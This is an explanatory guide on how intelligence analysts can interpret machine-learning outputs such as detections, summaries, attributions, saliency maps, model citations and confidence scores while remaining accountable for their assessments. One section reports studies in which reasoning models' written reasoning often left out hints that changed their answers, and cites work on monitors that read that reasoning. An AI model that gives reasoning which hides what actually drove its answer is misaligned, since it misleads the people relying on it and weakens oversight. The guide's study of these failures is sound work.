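# How intelligence analysts without technical training can interpret machine-learning outputs and remain accountable for their judgements

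## What do machine-learning systems give an intelligence analyst?

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from incomplete and often unreliable information so that a government can decide what to do. An all-source analyst combines every kind of reporting, from informants' accounts and intercepted messages to satellite images and newspapers, into an assessment, which is the finished written judgement that an agency issues. Assessments are written for decision-makers, who may be officials, ministers or commanders. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers build a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules for it. These systems now give analysts detections in images, ranked lists, translations, summaries and drafts.

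Intelligence agencies adopted machine-learning systems because they had too much to read. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, estimates that it would take millions of people to get through everything available. A 2019 Deloitte study estimated that AI could save each all-source analyst more than 45 working days a year, though that is a consultancy's projection and not a measurement.

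Agencies want more of these tools, but it is harder to establish how widely they use them, because their plans and reorganisations do not show how many assessments already rely on a machine-learning output. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed adoption, though more for cybersecurity and computer networks than for analysis, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 then ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and to work more with companies. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes the reorganisations under way by September. The National Security Agency planned a new centre for AI, due to reach full capacity in January 2027,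 and the CIA reshaped its digital directorate and opened a single office for dealing with industry.

### From collection to the decision-maker

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle with four functions. Officials set a requirement (tasking), agencies gather relevant material (collection), assessment bodies combine and weigh it (all-source analysis), and the finished product goes to decision-makers (dissemination). In practice, all four run at once, and people at each stage talk to those at the others. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that two British intelligence bodies commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, points out that a machine's output can enter at either collection or analysis.

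How much an analyst knows about a machine-learning output depends on where it enters the work. In an invented example, a detection system marks a shape in a satellite photograph of a port as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.81. An imagery specialist at the collecting agency agrees and reports "one probable launcher at the north quay". The all-source analyst receives that sentence, along with an intercepted call that other software transcribed and translated, and writes that the country is probably preparing a missile test. A reviewer checks the draft, and the minister reads a paragraph. The specialist's report left out the score and the fact that a machine marked the shape first. If the analyst had instead asked a language model to summarise two hundred reports at her own desk, she would at least know that a machine had written the summary. Both cases also involve a model owner, the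 office that approves, tests and maintains the system, whose staff the analyst may never meet.

In that example, the analyst's own contribution is to infer a test from the launcher. Dstl separates puzzles, which more information can solve, from mysteries, where the answer depends on human behaviour and the analyst can only work out what to watch for. Whether there is a launcher on the quay is a puzzle, but what the government means to do with it is a mystery, as are most of the questions ministers ask.

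### How a trained system produces an output

To build the launcher detector, developers collect images in which people have already marked the launchers. The system is essentially a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The developers run an image through it, compare the result with the human marking, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times across the whole collection. The finished formula turns the pixels of any new image into a score. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software draws a box for the analyst when the score is above it.

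The numbers in the formula reflect whatever patterns separated the marked images from the rest, rather than a definition of a launcher. Those patterns may include the shape of the vehicle, but may equally include the concrete pads that the launchers in the training pictures happened to stand on.

Large language models, which power most current summarising and drafting tools, are made by applying the same procedure to text. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic process adjusts the numbers according to how far off the prediction was. Further training makes the model more likely to follow instructions. When asked for a summary, it writes one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it, and this process produces false sentences that are as fluent as the true ones.

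Both kinds of system depend on new material resembling the material they were trained on. Hughes and colleagues cite a general 2022 study, which did not test intelligence tools, in which the performance of machine-learning models decayed over time in 91 per cent of cases as the data drifted away from the training data. Intelligence data has an additional cause of drift, because some targets deliberately change their appearance to avoid being recognised.

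### The kinds of output and how each goes wrong

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real object. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Misses are harder to notice because they leave an ordinary-looking picture that nobody has a reason to open, while a false alarm puts a box on the screen that a specialist can check and reject.

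Ranking, or triage, makes this worse because its purpose is to determine what people will not read. Suppose software orders 10,000 reports by likely relevance and the analyst has time for 200. If the report that matters is ranked 900th, her picture will be wrong even if everything she reads is accurate. Hughes and colleagues compare the danger to searching one haystack again and again while the rest of the field goes unexamined. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which the system's selections influence what the agency collects next, the new data resembles the old, and the system's confidence scores rise.

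Errors in transcription and translation tend to be small and local, but a dropped "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a misheard surname can identify the wrong person. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, called such mistakes still common and asked whether a translated quotation can stand for what the speaker meant. The technology has improved a great deal since, so their remark about frequency is dated. Their question still matters because an analyst who cannot read the original cannot tell on her own when a fluent translation is wrong.

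Summaries can invent details or merge two reports into one event. More often, they leave out information, and caveats are easily lost. For example, "A source with no direct access claims that the unit has moved" becomes "the unit has moved". Blasch and colleagues warned that software summarising many documents at once gave inconsistent results, and that users should check the sources before relying on it. Hughes and colleagues say language models should cite their sources accurately so that analysts can verify what they read, but citations do not reveal reports that the summary left out.

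A draft supplies an argument as well as information, because it presents a main judgement, puts points in order of importance and includes only some of the alternatives. (The CIA has gone as far as producing a whole report by machine, which a later section discusses.) Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system trained on past military intelligence, which might repeat old assessments instead of accounting for present circumstances. An analyst editing such a draft would then start from an old assessment without having chosen to.

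Machine-learning systems often work in chains. For example, one system transcribes an intercepted call, a second translates the transcript, and a third summarises the translation. If, for illustration, each stage preserved the crucial point 95 times in 100 and the failures were independent, the point would survive all three stages about 86 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An analyst who knows only how reliable the last stage is will therefore overrate the whole chain.

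### Why analysts have written standards

Today's rules for intelligence assessments came out of a failure that did not involve machine learning. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and was making chemical weapons again. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no stocks of biological agent and no credible sign of renewed chemical production. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements on Iraqi weapons. It said one of the main causes was their failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

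The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq describes failures that will be familiar to anyone who works from outputs that other people produced. Virtually all the information on mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was a fabricator. Defense Department collectors had failed to vet him, CIA analysts relied on his account because it fitted what they already believed, and intelligence leaders did not tell policymakers about his flaws. Claims from another source, already known to be a fabricator, stayed in circulation because no uniform rule required agencies to recall bad reporting. Daily briefing items on one subject gave the impression that confirmation was mounting, even when every item came from the same source. The commission blamed poor collection and poor tradecraft (the profession's working methods) and found no evidence that political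 pressure caused any of these failures.

A faulty model can cause that last problem on a larger scale. If several agencies run their material through the same model, they can all report the same error and appear to confirm one another independently.

Britain's own inquiry, led by Lord Butler, reported in July 2004. According to the Arms Control Association, it criticised over-reliance on questionable human sources. It also found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 may have left readers believing there was "fuller and firmer intelligence behind the judgments than was the case" (quoted in PBS, 2004). Butler's remedies were access to a wide range of information, candour about the reliability of sources, and a culture that welcomes challenge. In 2005 the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for a community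 that the Joint Intelligence Organisation puts at over 1,700 analysts. In 2016, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war added that decision-makers must understand how robust the evidence is.

In the United States, Congress wrote requirements for analysis into law in 2004, and ODNI turned them into Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires every analytic product to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

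1. Describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements.
3. Distinguish intelligence information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show relevance to the customer and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how judgements have changed or stayed the same.
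8. Make accurate judgements and assessments.
9. Use effective visual information where appropriate.

PHIA (2025) published the current British list of eight Common Analytical Standards. Assessments should be independent of outside influence, clear in their reasoning, comprehensive in their use of relevant information, and auditable through full references. They should also be relevant to the question, rigorous in method, objective about the analyst's own assumptions, and timely enough to be useful.

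### What an opaque output does to the standards

Neither list makes an exception for evidence that the analyst could not inspect. Under the US standard on sourcing, ODNI expects a product to cover matters such as the accuracy, completeness and age of the information, possible deception, and technical aspects of how an agency collected it. For a detector, the equivalent would be an account of which images trained it, who labelled them and how it performs on this sort of terrain. Blasch and colleagues proposed that AI products carry a standard label with much of this information, including the intended use and the data that most influenced a given prediction. A model owner could supply most of the label from records of how the system was built, but those records would not show which data most influenced a particular prediction.

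Analysts have a duty to separate information from judgement, and machine-learning outputs can make this difficult. A box marked "launcher" is closer to a judgement, although it looks like information, because it results from a training set, a labelling decision and a threshold. No person in the analyst's chain may have consciously made that judgement. Summaries add to the difficulty when they present a source's claim and the software's inference in the same tone. An analyst who cannot distinguish information from judgement in these outputs cannot show her reader which is which.

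British analysts' work must also be auditable. PHIA expects them to keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes giving the main evidence for every judgement and any contradictory information that affects it. If a note cites a machine summary, the auditor is led to the summary rather than to the original sources. Hughes and colleagues observe that these sources may differ widely in reliability. The analyst can go back to the originals and cite those, but Hughes and colleagues also warn that checking by hand may use up the time the tool saved.

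Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI can itself breach the standards' duty to be comprehensive, because analysts will miss patterns and connections in material that no human has time to open. The Iraq estimate, which was built on very little information, gives this argument some force. But triage software can narrow what an analyst reads as well as widen it. Which effect is larger depends on what she would have read without the tool, and the study cannot measure that because its main evidence is interviews, focus groups and one tabletop exercise.

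### Who can see inside, and who answers

People often confuse interpretability with explanation. Interpretability is how far a person can tell why a system gave an output and when it is likely to be wrong. An explanation is something the system or its makers offer to show why it gave that output. A system can have either without the other. A simple rule that flags any ship whose transponder has been off for six hours is interpretable even if nobody explains it, while a language model can give a fluent explanation for an answer that it reached in some other way.

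Responsibility and accountability concern people. To be responsible is to have a task and a duty to do it properly: the model owner is responsible for testing the detector, the analyst for weighing what it reports. To be accountable is to have to explain and justify a judgement to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. Several people can share responsibility for an assessment that only one of them will have to defend in front of a minister or an inquiry. (ICD 505, the US directive on AI, belongs to the later discussion of who that should be.)

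Hughes and colleagues hold the body that produces an assessment ultimately responsible for evaluating a system's accuracy and error rates, and they expect its analysts to account for the system's limits in their conclusions. But the person who signs the assessment usually cannot examine the system. She may lack the training, or she may lack access because another agency or a contractor built it or because the training data is classified at a level she is not cleared for. With the largest models, even full access and a doctorate would not let her trace a particular output to its causes, and the developers often cannot do so either. Better technical education for analysts would therefore solve only part of the problem. When she cannot examine the system, she has to judge its output by the system's record on similar cases, other evidence that bears on the question, and any explanation provided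 with the output.

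## What can an explanation tell someone without technical training?

An explanation may be a list of reasons, a coloured patch on a photograph or a set of footnotes. It is plausible if it fits what the analyst already knows about the subject, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. An analyst who knows her region can tell from reading an explanation whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

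Designers have not settled what a good explanation looks like either. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most work in the field relied on the researchers' own intuition. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) still found studies contradicting one another about what users need. Explanations that raised users' confidence in one system raised doubts in another.

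### Lists of what moved the score

Feature attribution divides the credit for a score among the details (features) the system took in. Suppose a system scores ships from 0 to 100 for likely smuggling, using four yes-or-no details. One ship had its transponder off, came from a sanctioned port, changed owner recently and loaded at night. It scores 80. A ship with none of these details scores 10.

The analyst cannot see inside the system, where the silent transponder adds 20 points, the port adds 15, the change of owner adds 5 and the night loading adds none. The combination of the silent transponder and the port adds another 30.

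Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one popular attribution method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in 2016. It builds a simple imitation of the system that holds only near the case in question:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the ship's record, switching details off at random.
2. It runs every copy through the system and notes the score.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real ship.
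4. It finds the simple sum, with one number for each detail, that best reproduces those scores.

The analyst sees the numbers from the last step.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The software starts from a baseline, here the ship with none of the four details, and adds the details one at a time, noting how far the score rises at each step. The order matters, so it works through all 24 possible orders and takes the average. The transponder adds 20 points when it comes before the port and 50 when it comes after. Each happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share is (12 × 20 + 12 × 50) / 24 = 35. (Real systems have too many features for this, so the software estimates the average from a sample, and the baseline is usually a collection of real cases.)

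| Detail | SHAP | LIME, if only copies with one change count |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder off | 35 | 50 |
| Sanctioned port | 30 | 45 |
| Recent change of owner | 5 | 5 |
| Loaded at night | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. SHAP divides the 70-point difference between scores of 10 and 80 among the details, while this version of LIME shows how far the score would drop if one detail were different. If LIME gave every copy equal weight, its numbers would match SHAP's. When an analyst gets "transponder: 50" from one tool and "transponder: 35" from another, the difference comes from how the tools calculate their numbers, not from a disagreement about the ship.

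Neither column shows that 30 of the points came from the combination of the transponder and the port. She would be wrong to apply the list to another ship, because a silent transponder on a vessel from an ordinary port adds only 20 points.

The list describes the score, which rests on whatever patterns the training data contained. The more tempting misreading is to treat the list as the reason the ship is suspicious. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) warn that people can mistake the correlations inside such systems for causes. *AI and system developers* is a guide from the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British intelligence agencies partly fund. According to the guide, a short list suits human memory, but people can invent a story to fit almost any combination of features, especially a story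 they already favoured.

CREST recommends letting analysts ask "what if?" by changing a detail and running the system again. In the example, switching the transponder back on lowers the score from 80 to 30, and changing only the port lowers it to 35. Changing both lowers it to 15, a fall of 65 points, which is less than the separate falls of 50 and 45 combined. Using only subtraction, the analyst can see that the two details overlap in their effect on the score, though this teaches her about the system rather than about smuggling.

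### Highlighted images and similar cases

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's score. One way to make one is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how far the score falls.

If the map for the missile launcher at the port highlights the concrete beneath the vehicle, the analyst has good reason to distrust the detection. She learns much less if it highlights the vehicle itself, because the map would look the same whether the system responded to the vehicle's shape, its shadow or its paint. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

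So it is easier to spot a bad reason from a map than to confirm a good one. CREST says that users find maps of systems that play video games intuitive and infer a strategy from them, but the system may be following a different one. Baber and colleagues say it can be hard to tell from a map whether the system used the highlighted features at all.

Other tools show past cases. *Introspective Self-Explanations for Report Generation in Intelligence Analysis* describes AHEAD, a tool that uses earlier cases to build evidence for and against a hypothesis about a new situation. Analysts are familiar with precedents, and a specialist can open an old case and say why it differs from the present one. But the software's measure of similarity determines which cases appear, and the display does not show which resemblance mattered. It also leaves out similar cases that support the opposite conclusion unless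 the tool searches for them, as AHEAD does.

Five matching precedents may all be photographs of one site that one person labelled. A single labelling mistake would then explain all five, even though they look like five pieces of evidence.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to a system by altering the system and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They cannot establish faithfulness by asking whether the explanation seems sensible.

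In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when they remove features at random. The test is easy to run but hard to interpret for images, because a photograph with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. In another test, researchers plant a known cause, such as a mark on every training picture of one class, and check whether the explanation identifies it.

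In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scrambled the numbers that image classifiers had learned, so that the classifiers could no longer recognise anything, and then made the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Others, including a widely used one called guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked much as before. Those maps mostly traced edges in the photograph, so they would have looked convincing even for a classifier that could not recognise anything.

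An analyst cannot run that test herself, and a map that fails it looks no worse than one that passes. The model owner has to run it on the system in use before anyone shows her the maps.

### The reasoning a language model writes out

Many language models now write out a chain of steps before they answer. These steps look like the most helpful explanation because they are in ordinary prose and resemble the way an analyst would justify a judgement.

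In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

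Intelligence material contains many hints that could steer a model's answer, such as a confident sentence in a weak report. The wording of the analyst's own question could also steer it ("What evidence confirms that the unit has moved?"). The model's stated reasoning might then include other, more respectable grounds instead.

Other results are more encouraging. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used harder hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps. The written reasoning nearly always showed those steps. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a second model detected misbehaviour much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers.

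These findings are compatible. When a model needs written steps to reach an answer, as in a long calculation or a comparison of dates across twenty reports, the steps are reasonable evidence of how it got there. When a slight influence is enough to change the answer, the steps may not mention it. Most questions of interpretation are closer to the second case. The percentages come from models that companies have since replaced, so an agency would need to repeat the test on the model it uses. It would also need to find out whether its analysts see the full reasoning or only a summary, which is all some commercial products display.

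An analyst can run a crude version of the hint test herself. She can reword the question neutrally, or remove the report she suspects influenced the answer, then ask again and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Cited sources

A citation is the only kind of explanation that an analyst can check completely with the skills she already has, because she can open the source and read it.

An analyst who checks a model's citations should expect to find errors. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. A language model did the checking, and doctors reviewed a sample of its verdicts. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search,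 one of the better systems, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found similar problems with AI assistants' answers about news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four popular assistants and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent.

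Neither study covered intelligence reports. A tool that searches a fixed collection of an agency's own documents avoids some of the hazards of the open web, and newer models may cite more accurately. But intelligence reports have other hazards, such as easily lost caveats and claims that trace back to one informant, so figures from medicine or news cannot replace a test on intelligence reports.

Unlike attributions, maps and written reasoning, citations can be useful even if they do not reflect how the model produced its output. A model may write a sentence from patterns learned in training and attach a document afterwards. If the document supports the sentence, the analyst can base her judgement on the document, regardless of how the model produced the sentence. She still needs to do her own search for any reports the summary left out.

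### Explanations that an analyst can challenge

The explanations so far all go one way, from the software to the reader. In *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, a report for CREST, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2021) argue that one-way explanation leaves out most of what people do when they explain things to each other. They define explanation as how two parties establish and maintain common ground. Both must agree on which features of a situation deserve attention and why those features are relevant.

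Baber and colleagues separate relevance into three levels. A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together, a belief explains why they do, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to action. They illustrate these levels with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which boxes travel by yacht and van. Different reports describe the contents as "machine parts", "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. Software might group these reports together, which would be a cluster. An analyst might then form the belief that all the boxes hold the powder and that the innocent descriptions are a cover. The policy would be to ask for forensic reports on the boxes the police have recovered.

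LIME, SHAP and most alert screens show only features and clusters, so the analyst has to decide for herself what they mean. She may then mistake her own theory for the machine's output.

The analyst also needs to be able to object. In the framework, she can dispute the features ("why does this van count?") or their relevance ("what if the boxes really did contain machine parts?"). Baber and colleagues found that designers had paid much less attention to such challenges than to presenting the machine's explanations.

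CREST's summary of the 2021 report turns the framework into five guidelines. Explanations should include the relevant causes and the relevant features, suit their audience, allow interaction and, where necessary, give people something to act on. The 2022 paper adds that designers should make clear whether they are offering a cluster, a belief or a policy, and let users test it with counter-examples. CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves* suggests that future systems should discuss the options and their likely consequences instead of giving a single answer.

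The guidelines are based on reviews of existing research and on workshops, so they are informed advice whose effectiveness hasn't been tested. They also predate the spread of chatbots, which have made it easy to discuss a conclusion with a model but less certain that the discussion is useful. If an analyst asks a language model why it reached a conclusion, it will answer, and it will often revise its answer if she objects. Both replies are newly generated text, and may reflect how the model reached its conclusion no more faithfully than the written reasoning in Anthropic's experiment did. If she wants to know how the output would have changed without a particular report, she should remove the report and run the request again rather than ask the model to imagine it missing.

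### What analysts need from a conversational system

*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Sam Hepenstal, a researcher at Dstl, and his colleagues Zhang and Wong, reports interviews with six experienced defence intelligence analysts, each of whom described a memorable task from start to finish. One said that recording caveats and assumptions was essential because others would later challenge them. Another said that nobody can research everything, so an analyst has to report what she did as well as what she found. Analysts cannot do either if the system they use hides how it searched.

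*Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily an explanation can fail. An analyst asks whether two people are linked, and the system replies "No link found." The reply is fluent and may be accurate, but she cannot tell what it rules out, because she does not know whether the system looked only for direct contact or also for connections through other people. The same question may even trigger a different search later if the system has changed.

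The researchers concluded that users need an explanation of the data behind an answer and must also be able to inspect the system's goals and constraints, meaning what it was set to find and where it stopped searching. They built a prototype called Pan on this principle, drawing on 658 specific questions from interviews with four analysts. When a user asks how two things are connected, Pan searches for the shortest chain of up to three links and displays a description of that rule. If it finds no link, the analyst can report and defend the narrower claim that there is no link within three steps.

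*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) describes a test of Pan with ten working analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. They had to work out who owned a phone that had sent the message "I'll buy the gun." All ten saw a diagram of the data behind each answer, and five also saw the descriptions of goals and constraints. Those five made fewer mistaken remarks about how the system worked (p = 0.005) and had fewer pauses of more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They also made more correct remarks about the system, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.042).

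The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the case, and every analyst reached a plausible hypothesis. With five people in each group and five separate tests, only the first two results would survive a standard correction for multiple testing. The scenario also had no provably right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the descriptions made anyone's conclusion more accurate. It does suggest that a few plain sentences about what a search covered can prevent misunderstandings that a diagram of the results does not. (Whether explanations in general improve people's decisions is a larger question with a larger set of experiments, which a later section takes up.)

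### Readable models or tested ones

If explanations of opaque systems are hard to trust, an agency could refuse to use those systems for important work, as Rudin recommends. Her main argument is that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where.

Rudin also disputes that simpler models are necessarily less accurate. US courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. She cites a model made up of a few rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant's lawyer could read those rules in a minute and notice if the number of previous offences was wrong.

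London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, takes the opposite view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, an agency should ask for proof that a system performs well rather than an explanation of how it works. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, also accepts in its policy briefing *Explainable AI* that explainability might not always be the priority.

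The view matters in practice for imagery. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a system that searched about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. The system matched human analysts' 90 per cent accuracy and worked eighty times faster. Nobody can write a short list of rules for recognising a missile site from pixels. Rudin and other researchers have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but the user still has to work out how they are alike.

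But intelligence agencies cannot test as medicine does, by counting the patients who recover in a drug trial. Dstl notes that analysts rarely know what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and that there may be too little data for a statistically sound experiment. Old test results are also less useful when targets deliberately disguise themselves.

The better policy probably depends on the material. Where a system combines a few meaningful details, as in the ship example, an agency should prefer a readable model and ask anyone proposing an opaque one to show how much accuracy it adds. For images, speech and long documents, a readable model is not an option, but the agency can reasonably demand tested performance and sources that people can check. For example, a specialist can reopen the photograph, or a linguist can replay the call. This safeguard is weakest for ranking,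 so an agency that relies on an opaque ranking system needs someone to read a sample of the items it ranked lowest.

### Questions for the analyst and for the model owner

With the output, its explanation and the original material in front of her, an analyst can answer these questions herself:

- Are the details in the explanation true of this case? If the list gives weight to a silent transponder, was the transponder in fact off?
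- Does the explanation point to something that should not matter, such as the concrete under a vehicle?
- Does each cited passage exist, and does it support the sentence with its caveats intact?
- Does the output change when she alters one detail, removes one report or words the question neutrally?
- What did the system search, and where did it stop? (If the display does not show this, the question goes to the model owner.)

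Other questions need access to the system, its test records or its training data, and no amount of care in reading an explanation will answer them:

- Has this explanation method passed a faithfulness test on this system, and what did the test consist of?
- What baseline do the attributions use, and would a different one change the order of the list?
- How often is the system right on material like this, from this region and this sensor or language?
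- Who labelled the training examples, and what might have separated the classes by accident?
- Have the system or the targets changed since the last test?

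## How should an analyst read a system's score or stated confidence?

The detector in the port example gave the supposed launcher a score of 0.81. It could be badly wrong to read that as an 81 per cent chance of a launcher on the quay, or to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance.

Training did not guarantee that nine out of ten new images scoring 0.9 would contain a launcher. The score looks like a probability because the last step of the detector's formula squeezes its result into the range from 0 to 1. If half the training images contained launchers but hardly any of the new images do, scores that were right on average in training will be far too high in use. Some scores are not probabilities at all. Face-matching software may report how similar two photographs are, and a search tool's relevance score may only rank documents.

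### What a flag is worth when launchers are rare

Suppose an agency divides its satellite images of a region into 10,000 tiles, and 10 of them contain a missile launcher. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles. It therefore flags 9 tiles with launchers and about 100 without. A specialist who checks all 109 will find a launcher in about 8 per cent of them.

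| Measure | Formula | In this search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | launcher tiles flagged ÷ all launcher tiles | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | empty tiles flagged ÷ all empty tiles | 100 ÷ 9,990 = 1% |
| Precision | launcher tiles flagged ÷ all tiles flagged | 9 ÷ 109 = 8% |

An analyst looking at a flagged tile needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged tiles that hold launchers. The easiest mistake is to use the 90 per cent recall instead, which is the share of launchers that the detector flags. Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate (how common launchers are among the tiles). Around a missile base where 1,000 of 10,000 tiles held launchers, the same detector would flag 900 of those tiles and 90 empty ones, for a precision of 91 per cent.

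Overall accuracy, the share of all tiles the detector gets right, is even less useful here. It is 99 per cent in the original search, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent.

The detector is still useful at a precision of 8 per cent. A flag raises the chance that a tile contains a launcher from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, and the specialist has 109 tiles to open instead of 10,000. But an analyst who wrote "probable launcher" based on a flag alone would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. The detector also missed one launcher, which is in one of the 9,891 unflagged tiles.

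### Turning scores into frequencies

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its statements prove true. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the standard test that a system should be right in about 80 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 80 per cent. To apply the test, the model owner groups past outputs into bands by score, has people check them, and compares the average score in each band with the share that proved correct.

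Here is an invented table for the launcher detector, from a search ten times as large:

| Score | Average score | Tiles flagged | Launchers found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 350 | 28 | 8% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.95 | 140 | 50 | 36% |

The score of 0.81 from the port falls in the middle band, where 8 per cent of the flags were launchers.

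Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. For each band they take the gap between the average score and the share correct, ignoring the sign, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |average score − share correct|

The summary figure for this detector is about 0.63, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The analyst needs the table more than this figure, because the table lets her replace the detector's score with a frequency. She also needs the number of cases in each band, since a share based on five tiles means very little.

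The scores in the table are very poor estimates of probability, but they are still useful for deciding which flags to check first. A flag in the top band is eighteen times as likely to be right as one in the bottom band, so the specialist should start with the top band. Researchers call this ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones "discrimination", and a system can be well calibrated without it. Software that gave every tile in the original search a 0.1 per cent chance of holding a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which tiles to check.

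### Adding a second source

Odds make it easier to combine a flag with other evidence. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The analyst updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how often that evidence appears when the claim is true divided by how often it appears when the claim is false.

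1. Before the search, 10 tiles have a launcher and 9,990 do not, so the odds for any one tile are 1 to 999.
2. The detector flags 90 per cent of launcher tiles and 1 per cent of empty ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 90. The odds become 90 to 999, or about 8 per cent.
3. An informant who knows nothing about the detector reports a launcher at the same place. If such a report is ten times as common when a launcher is there, the odds become 900 to 999, or about 47 per cent.

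Two fairly strong pieces of evidence have still left the launcher slightly less likely than not, because launchers were so rare to begin with.

Now suppose that the second report is a bulletin from a partner agency that passed on the detector's output. The agency would have listed the tile whether or not it held a launcher, so the bulletin has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 8 per cent. An analyst who mistook the bulletin for an independent source as good as the informant would arrive at 47 per cent, and one who mistook it for a second, independent detector would arrive at 89 per cent. The pre-war briefings on Iraq contained the same mistake, with items from a single source seeming to confirm one another.

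Many sources are only partly independent of the detector. An imagery specialist who re-examines the flagged picture brings knowledge that the detector lacks, but the same shadows could mislead her. An informant who has never heard of the detector is also not fully independent if both could have mistaken the same decoy for a launcher. The analyst will seldom have an exact likelihood ratio for a human source, but she can ask how often she would expect to see this report if there were no launcher, and whether something that could have fooled the detector could have fooled the source too.

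### Why test results may not carry over

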